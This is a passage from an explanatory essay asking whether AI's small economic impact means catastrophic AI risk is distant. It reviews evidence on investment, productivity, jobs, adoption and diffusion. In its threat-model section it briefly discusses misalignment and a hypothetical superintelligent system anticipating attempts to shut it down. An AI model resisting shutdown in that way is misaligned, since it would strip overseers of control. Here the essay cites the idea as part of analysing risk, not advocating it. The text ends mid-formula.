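# Does AI's limited economic and social impact so far mean that serious AI risk is still distant?

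## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The argument from limited impact is that artificial intelligence (AI) has so far changed the economy and society little, so AI systems must become far more capable before they could cause a catastrophe. Many people who make this argument also conclude that work on catastrophic risk can wait. Governments and researchers have limited money and attention, so they will usually put harms already under way, such as fraud or job losses, ahead of a danger that seems far off.

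The strongest AI models have moved well beyond the chatbots of 2023. As of December 2026, they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described agents as reliable only on some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, though finishing a task reliably is a stricter test than finishing it often. The report also said that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

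### Terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tries it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Impact* is the change AI has made in the economy or society compared with what would have happened without it. A capability can have little impact simply because few people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, give the example of "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Nearly a year after the first of these came out, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the mode automatically, so that users no longer had to switch it on themselves.

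*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and society, including any reorganisation firms need to use it well. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Most of the impact comes with diffusion, possibly years after the capability first appears.

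*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists often define it by a large jump in growth, but the bar varies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires practically irreversible change across all of society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines that, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The choice affects the argument because a very high bar makes it easy to show that today's AI falls far short, but hard to believe that AI must clear the bar before it can cause a catastrophe.

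Here, *catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" for human extinction. "Catastrophic" suits this subject better because it also covers disasters short of extinction, such as a pandemic that kills many millions. An AI system would probably need less capability to cause such a pandemic than to cause extinction.

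*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues, quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, also include aims that conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. Misalignment can lead to catastrophe, but so can deliberate misuse by people, which does not require the system to have any aims of its own.

### Four premises, two conclusions

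In its strongest form the argument has four premises.

1. AI's impact so far is small.
2. The small impact shows limited capability. Much more capable systems would already have changed the economy.
3. Catastrophic risk needs capabilities at least as great as those that would transform the economy.
4. The remaining rise in capability is large, and it will be slow enough, or visible enough, that preparation can wait.

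Premises 1 to 3 support the *modest conclusion* that capabilities must rise substantially before catastrophe is likely. The *strong conclusion* that the risk is not pressing now also requires premise 4.

Some notation shows why. Let C be the present level of capability, T the level that would transform the economy, and K the level at which catastrophe becomes likely. Premises 1 and 2 put C well below T, and Premise 3 puts K at or above T, so K is well above C. This is the modest conclusion, and it doesn't involve time. If capability rises at an average rate r, the gap closes in (K − C)/r years, which could be two years or thirty. Let L be the lead time for safeguards, the number of years they take to become effective once work on them begins. Waiting is safe only while (K − C)/r is greater than L, or if some clear warning will arrive at least L years before capability reaches K. Premise 4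 is that one of these conditions holds. Its opening claim, that the remaining rise is large, only repeats the modest conclusion, so the case for waiting depends on its claims about pace and warning.

Comparing K and T also assumes that all abilities lie on a single scale, so that a system strong enough for one purpose is strong enough for every less demanding one. But Bengio and colleagues describe actual capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. If the skills that make AI dangerous differ from those that make it profitable, K and T are levels of two different things, and premise 3 cannot simply order them.

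Premise 2 is an inference from small impact to limited capability, and its strength depends on how quickly a highly capable system would have had a visible effect. Small impact is evidence against great capability only to the extent that it would be less likely if capability were great than if it were limited. That difference is considerable if firms reorganise within months, but it nearly disappears if they take a decade to adopt any new technology, and flat productivity figures are then very weak evidence of what the systems can do.

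### Who argues this way

People tend to state only parts of the argument. Its best-known slogan comes from *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, a July 2024 essay by the American neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel accepted premise 1 as of that summer, citing *The Economist* on the lack of a productivity surge. His proposed explanation, which he calls the "supply paradox", is that AI learns best where training data is abundant, but whatever people produce in abundance, such as internet commentary, tends to be worth little.

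But Hoel did not infer that the risk was small. He complained that society had taken on a new danger and got almost nothing for it. He wrote that existential risks "don't seem immediate to me, they are still present", and accepted that they might take a hundred years to materialise. His view is also dated because high-functioning AI agents, which he noted did not yet exist, are now in daily use. He had named them as the most fundamental test of whether intellectual ability brings power-seeking with it.

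The inference appears in the comments beneath the essay at The Intrinsic Perspective. One reader reasoned that systems with high intelligence and agency drive up both productivity and "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a lack of usefulness was evidence that the danger had not grown much either. Another put both the risk and the economic effect at "basically" zero. Those comments amount to premises 1 to 3, and they make a reasonable case. Hoel replied that the two should rise together in theory but so far looked decoupled, with sizeable progress in capability and basically no direct economic gain. A third reader could not imagine a high P(doom) without AI being very good at coding, which seemed reassuring in 2024, but AI has since become very good at it.

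Another comment identified a flaw in Hoel's comparison, which weighed the economic gains from today's AI against the dangers of AI a century from now. Similarly, today's small impact is at most evidence about the danger of today's systems. Any conclusion about later systems also requires a claim about how capability will change.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most forceful case for premise 2 in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He dismissed slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". He argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that a human-like AI should fit in even faster, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a system that had already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while he estimated that the AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what human-level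 systems would bring in. He concluded that the models were far less capable than human knowledge workers. He also expected human-level systems within a decade or two, so even someone who firmly accepts premise 2 may expect a fairly short timeline.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view of premise 2. They expect impact to come slowly even if capabilities advance fast, because users, organisations and laws adapt slowly. Yet they too are fairly relaxed about the speed of AI development, because they think risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy a system, and deployment leaves many points at which to intervene. They say their economic and safety cases hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Refuting premise 2 would not undermine their position.

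*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, July 2023) gives the fullest defence of premise 3. It argues that AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have reason to dispense with humans only in a fully automated economy, where mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without them. This argument has some force against the claim that a rogue AI would cause human extinction, but it does not cover catastrophe in the wider sense. The essay itself concedes that flawed and not very intelligent AI could cause millions of deaths, for example if a state built it into nuclear strike systems.

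The "visible" half of premise 4 comes from the same essay, which treats each major step towards full automation as a checkpoint that would show when the hypothetical risk was becoming more pressing. Swoboda and colleagues set this reasoning out formally and found it weakest for checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because the system could anticipate attempts to shut it down. They thought the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, was more promising. But that checkpoint requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they have built it, and then to agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading lab paused after a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month delay. One refusal, at a time when the danger was far from obvious, is weak evidence about how labs would behave later. The problem of recognition seems more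 serious, and it is tied to premise 3, because economic upheaval can serve as a warning only if it comes before catastrophe.

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings on 11 July 2025, clearly states the "slow" half of the argument. It denies that existential risk is "the pressing problem alarmists think it is" and holds that "there is still plenty of time" to solve alignment. Brookings based this on AI's capabilities rather than on economic statistics. It argued that returns to larger training runs were diminishing, and cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a human technician's level. The claim about time depended mostly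 on this last point, because Brookings took self-improvement to be the path from general intelligence to superintelligence. The point no longer holds, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

### Three meanings of "pressing"

Much of the disagreement over the strong conclusion comes from the word "pressing", which can mean that harm is likely now, that harm is likely soon, or that action is needed now. Action can be needed now even if harm is not likely soon. For example, a coastal town that probably won't flood in the next fifteen years still has to start on its sea wall now if the wall takes fifteen years to build.

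Premises 1 to 3 concern only whether catastrophe is likely now. How likely it is soon depends on how fast AI progresses. The need to act now also depends on that pace, as well as on how long preparations take, how much is at stake, and how early people might pass what the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk.

Recent sceptics mostly address how likely catastrophe is. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that he does not believe machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". His reasons are that AI is not yet superintelligent and that nobody has explained convincingly how it would kill everyone. He does not argue from economic impact. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is concerned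 with priorities. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he agreed that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but feared that the subject was crowding out policy on jobs and schools. One can hold that view while thinking catastrophe quite possible.

On the other side, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "pressing" to mean that action is needed now. Qureshi argues that even a 10% chance of a very rapid transformation within the next decade would justify preparing for it now, but grants that the work would be less urgent if human-level AI were many decades away. Richards and colleagues reject giving this risk top priority and compare it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however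 unlikely it is. That comparison works against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. A 10% chance is large enough to weigh as insurance weighs ordinary risks, so the dispute is then about whether 10% is a fair estimate and what early action would cost.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show that waiting too long would do less harm than acting too early, and AI's small impact to date is not enough to show this.

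## How much has AI changed the economy and society so far?

The most useful recent check on premise 1 comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence on investment, adoption, prices, employment and productivity. They found that investment in data centres had "climbed sharply" and that adoption was growing fast, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on the labour market were "small and somewhat mixed", and those on productivity also looked small. The paper came out on 12 November 2026, but most of the analysis dates from June, before the strongest models of the autumn. The economists think that AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects" and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

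These findings mix the effect of building AI with the effect of using it. Building AI means spending on data centres, chips and power, which raises demand while it lasts and would do so even if the finished models turned out to be useless. Using AI means that people and firms produce more, or different things, with its help. Premise 2 is an inference from small impact to limited capability, so only the impact of use matters for the rest of the argument.

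### The effect of building AI

The United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, roughly 2.5% of its gross domestic product (GDP). This already exceeds the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* suggests the current boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

AI data-centre spending has had a far smaller effect on US GDP than the amount spent. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 this extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Fed's 284-equation model of the US economy. As he explains in *What If?*, he adjusted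 the model until it reproduced what actually happened, then changed only the extra data-centre spending and solved it again.

Imports account for most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. GDP is the sum

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is consumption, I investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. When an American company buys $10 million of servers from abroad, I and M both rise by $10 million and GDP stays where it was. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with a share near 90% for computers and only about 10% for construction. That left around 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending.

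The stock market has added about as much again, because richer shareholders spend more. Seven companies tied to the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Including the extra spending raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6% of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. But share prices reflect what investors expect AI to earn later, so this part of the gain could vanish if those expectations changed.

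Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and can understate effects, partly because its parameters come from calmer times. Other estimates are somewhat larger. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that US GDP was about 0.5 percentage point higher in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the 2011–2022 trend. Their broader measure included software, power construction, and research and development. Even the larger estimate is modest for one of the biggest peacetime investment booms in American history.

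### Why some estimates are much higher

In November 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gave a much higher figure in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*. He attributed about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment. Fortune (2025) had reported an even higher share for the first half of 2025, when investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth.

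Shares like these divide the growth of one kind of spending by the growth of the whole economy. They count the full price of an imported server as AI's contribution, even though the accounts subtract the import separately. In a Fed note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) subtracted net imports of computers and parts. They still found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but in quarters when imports jumped, the subtraction cancelled much of the gross investment. Apollo's total also includes a lot of software spending, which Furman's data-centre figure leaves out. Imports matter less for software because American firms produce much of theirs at home, but a good deal of software spending has nothing to do with AI.

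The high figures also don't account for how the economy would have grown without the AI boom. The 92% came from Furman, who warned that growth would probably not have been near zero without the buildout, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors grow faster. He guessed that this might make up for about half of what the boom contributed. The US economy was already near full employment, so much of the labour and credit that went into data centres would have been used elsewhere. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise found that weaker housing investment was offsetting the data-centre surge for the time being.

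A rough conversion to shares of total growth makes the estimates easier to compare. If the US economy grew by about 2% a year from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, it grew by around 4.5% in total. Furman's 0.3% is then less than a tenth of that growth, and his 0.6% is about an eighth. These shares are far below 65%, and they are the better guide to how much difference the boom has made.

None of these figures measures what people do with AI. Apollo has also published *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*, and its *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* put the financial payoff to American companies outside tech at zero. These findings are compatible with AI investment driving growth, because investment can do so for years before buyers benefit much from what is being built.

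Building AI has also affected people who never use it, mostly through prices. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of software and of data-centre inputs such as memory chips had risen enough to push up headline inflation. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that Fed governor Lisa Cook saw similar pressure on construction wages, electricity and water. AI might eventually lower prices by making production cheaper, but the Minneapolis Fed had seen no sign of this by August.

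### How much people use it

The number of people using AI has grown very quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. In the United States, 40% of employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, according to a Gallup survey cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two.

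Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census Bureau study covering late 2025 and early 2026, which found that about 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones.

Much of this use is also light. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran a nationally representative survey of workers that linked AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. Workers used AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half did, so use varied a great deal among people doing nearly the same job. In November, economists similarly told Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, that use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set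 pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

A count of users is therefore a poor measure of impact, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who hands most of a day's work to agents. Better data would help. Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers still lack full answers to basic questions such as how many firms use AI and what they use it for.

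### Productivity

If AI made the economy much more efficient, the gain should eventually show up in productivity statistics. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) has been growing well, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread and probably has other causes.

Labour productivity can also rise without any improvement in technology. In the standard breakdown,

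growth in output per hour ≈ growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour,

where TFP is total factor productivity, the output from each combined unit of labour and capital, and α is capital's share of income. Filling the country with servers raises the last term even if nobody has found a better way to work. TFP is therefore the more telling measure, although it also moves with the business cycle, as firms work their staff and machines harder in good times. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that corrects for this. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, it grew by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. One year of TFP data is noisy, so the figure cannot rule out a modest gain from AI. It does make a large one hard to believe.

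Furman wrote in November that signs of higher productivity from AI exist "if you squint", but called them "debatable and not large". In July he had estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, as Feng (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Labour productivity grew by 2.1% a year on average over that period, which compounds to around 14% over six and a half years. AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of that growth. Furman thought that perhaps one firm in ten had worked out how to get large gains from AI, that most had yet to use it on any scale, and that some had become less productive for now because they had hired people to experiment with it.

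Gains are easier to find in individual tasks and sectors than across the whole economy. Soto and colleagues note that experiments on individual tasks consistently show improvements. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune in March that Goldman Sachs had found a boost of around 30% for two specific uses, but "no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level". The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), published in October, found that productivity in that sector had grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the overall economy.

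An effect from AI should appear first in the information sector, so this is the best evidence of an effect that the aggregate figures don't show, though it is not conclusive. When Soto and colleagues grouped industries by exposure to AI, the most exposed group had faster productivity growth, but its trend had changed little over time, so its productivity may always have grown faster. Carollo and colleagues found that companies producing AI models now make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, so some of the sector's growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

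Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, tried to isolate AI's effect using official industry accounts, which have no separate line for AI. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the result became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI had become pervasive. A moderate effect would probably still have appeared after that change, at least in the most exposed industries, so their finding fits a small or very recent effect.

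### Jobs

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment is about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment across age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It controlled for shocks to each firm, so company-wide cuts could not explain the result. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment fell by 16% relative to what the comparison implied, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

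Several details suggest that AI was the cause. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. They remained when the economists excluded technology firms, which weakens the theory that those firms were merely correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. They also remained when the economists excluded jobs that people can do remotely. Pay barely changed, so firms seem to have cut junior jobs rather than wages. The economists revised the paper in August 2026, and its main conclusion stood, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

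Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, because 2026 might be the first year in which AI use at work was widespread enough to matter. Using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, they compared recent graduates with graduates of earlier summers, older graduates, and young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

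Both studies could be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured unemployment among all recent graduates. If a graduate cannot find a junior programming job and takes one in sales instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment does not rise. Fairlie and Wu's household survey also included far fewer recent graduates than Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll database, so it could have missed a small effect. It probably would have detected the economy-wide collapse in entry-level hiring that some business leaders had predicted for that summer.

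Other evidence also suggests that the effect is narrow. In the Census Bureau study, 2% of firms reported job cuts due to AI, and two-thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to assist with tasks. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on surveys in New York and northern New Jersey. Highfill and Samuels even found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger workers. Brookings reviewed this research and called the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

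The word "premature" seems a little too strong for young workers in exposed occupations, given the size of the payroll data and the number of checks the result has passed. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues add that firms appear to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. That would explain why total unemployment has stayed moderate.

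### Social effects

Some of the largest changes have come in science. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a forty-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI had sped up reading, writing and analysis, and part of the delay had moved to testing and checking. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

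In mathematics, AI has changed how young researchers see their future. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports responses from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The most worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. But nearly all the responses came before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and researchers may have become more pessimistic since then.

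Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, although undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) linked the drop to AI and to the loss of entry-level coding work. No study has yet separated the effect of AI from that of generally weak hiring in technology. Even if AI is the main cause, students are reacting to what they expect AI to do to programming as well as to what it has already done. Expectations about AI can therefore change society before the technology does, and these students' choices will affect them for decades whether or not the expectations prove right.

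AI has also become a source of political information. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the October answers about how and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Nobody has shown that such errors kept many people from voting or changed a result. Cyberattacks and influence campaigns also affect society, but they are more direct evidence of how dangerous present systems are.

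### What GDP leaves out

Very little of this appears in GDP, which counts goods and services roughly at the prices people pay for them. A free chatbot adds little to GDP, however useful it is, and a new proof adds nothing, whether mathematicians or AI systems produce it. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, though the result added almost nothing directly to output.

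The internet offers a precedent. In 1998, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that it would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had (Smith, 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*). Later research found that online shopping and good internet access brought households large gains, many of which national accounts capture poorly.

Soto and colleagues also point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its fee. Its clients get the same contracts, but measured output drops unless the price index records the whole fall in price. Firms' spending on learning to use AI creates knowledge that will be valuable later, but the accounts mostly treat it as a current cost. And when one company buys AI to make something for another, the benefit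 may appear in the customer's industry, where nobody will attribute it to AI.

The gain from AI could be several times larger than economists have measured. If 200 million Americans each got $1,000 a year of value from free AI services, the total would be $200 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP, which is also Furman's estimate for the data-centre and stock-market booms together.

A transformation of the economy would be harder to miss. Hiding a single year of 10% growth, the kind of rate some enthusiasts predict, would require unmeasured benefits worth around $17,000 to each of those 200 million people. If AI did most of the work in an economy, the effects would also appear in measures that don't depend on GDP, such as payrolls, wages, tax receipts and company profits outside technology. Employment data count people, so errors in price indices don't affect them, and they show only the narrow changes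 described above.

### In what sense is the impact small?

Premise 1 holds for total output, productivity and employment in the United States up to about the middle of 2026. AI's effect on all three has been tiny compared with that of the Industrial Revolution, and no plausible correction for free services or better quality would change that. The premise is less certain for other countries, because nearly all the detailed evidence is American, and for the months since June, because the models improved quickly and the statistics lagged behind.

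Premise 1 is false if it means that AI has changed little of anything. More than a billion people use AI, it has redirected a large share of American investment, and it has probably made it harder for young people to start out in some occupations. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to mean only that the use of AI has not yet made the economy much more productive. Even that narrower claim describes what people have done with AI better than what AI can do, because so much of the use is shallow.

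## Is the effect small because adoption is slow or because AI lacks abilities?

AI's impact could be small because its abilities are limited, as Premise 2 assumes, or because adoption is slow. The statistics would be flat in either case. The argument from limited impact becomes stronger only if firms have tried to give AI more of their work and found that AI can't do it.

Small impact is stronger evidence of limited capability if firms adopt useful tools quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone considers great and limited capability equally likely at first, and expects a 90% chance of small impact if capability is limited. If firms adopt useful tools within months, the chance of small impact despite great capability might be only 10%. Seeing a small impact then raises the probability of limited capability from 50% to 90%. If adoption takes decades, the chance of small impact despite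 great capability might still be 80% after the first few years, and the same observation raises the probability of limited capability only to 53%.

### The case that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages: invention of new methods, innovation (turning those methods into products), adoption by people and firms, and diffusion through society. In slides with the same title and argument, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people building simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods may change little in the economy for years.

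Their best evidence comes from decisions in which mistakes hurt people. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, to make a decision about that person. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression with a few hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

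Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason adoption is slow, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. This example also supports the missing-abilities account, because any hospital that held back from using the tool was right to doubt that it worked well.

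Adoption is also slow where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of the knowledge in an organisation exists only in its employees' heads, so an AI product cannot learn it from documents. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, therefore has to find out for itself what works, and privacy concerns limit how much firms can learn from one another.

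In a September 2025 guide clarifying their position for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the model's effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Before GPT-5, for example, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

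The guide also explains why capable AI might add little even after people adopt it. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI can easily take over, and regulation or other outside constraints often hold up the steps that remain slow. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. In competitive fields such as law, rivals can also cancel out each other's gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, the lawyers produce more text and their clients are no better off.

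The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that until about 1920, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shaft. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change hiring and training, and they learned how by trial and error across many industries.

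An economist who applied premise 2 to electricity in 1910 would have concluded that it was of little use to factories. The precedent shows that a technology can have great potential and still have little impact for decades. It is weaker evidence that AI will take as long, because most offices already have the computers that AI runs through. Motors and power networks also improved over those forty years, so reorganisation does not explain the whole delay. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

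### Would an AI as able as a person need so much reorganisation?

The best reply to the adoption account rests on the fact that a person, unlike an electric motor, can suggest a better layout for the factory and learn a new job when the old one disappears. Patel makes this reply through his comparison to skilled immigrants, which he credits to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. He adds that hiring people is risky because employers find it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, a risk they would not face with another copy of a proven AI.

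This reply is strong for ordinary office work. Firms regularly hire new employees without redesigning themselves, so they could probably take on an AI with the same abilities. The reply is weaker for the safety-critical work that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, where even skilled people face long delays. A surgeon who moves abroad may need years to get a licence, and a hospital would want to know who is liable when an AI makes a mistake. The comparison with immigrants suggests that human-level AI would spread quickly through much of the economy but slowly through safety-critical work.

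AI has not spread like that, even in office jobs with few legal barriers, which is good evidence that it cannot yet replace a whole employee in most of them. But this is a narrower finding than "limited capability". Patel himself argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the main thing missing is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and building a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory would cost more than it was worth. A human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections.

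Patel had already argued that today's systems would not transform the economy even if progress stopped and firms had all the time they needed. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as denying that management is why America's largest companies have not rebuilt their work around language models. He expects developers to make some progress soon on AI that learns from experience, but thinks human-level learning may take another five to ten years.

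If Patel is right, AI has had little impact because it seriously lacks one ability, so its small impact doesn't show how good it is at other things. A system that forgets what a client told it last week may still prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Patel says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict.

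### Weak links

A single missing ability can hold back a whole economy if necessary work depends on it. Economists call such work a weak link.

Suppose that each product needs one hour of design and one hour of assembly. Two workers share the work and together finish one product an hour. If a is the speed of design and b the speed of assembly, both measured against the starting speed, output per hour is

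output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

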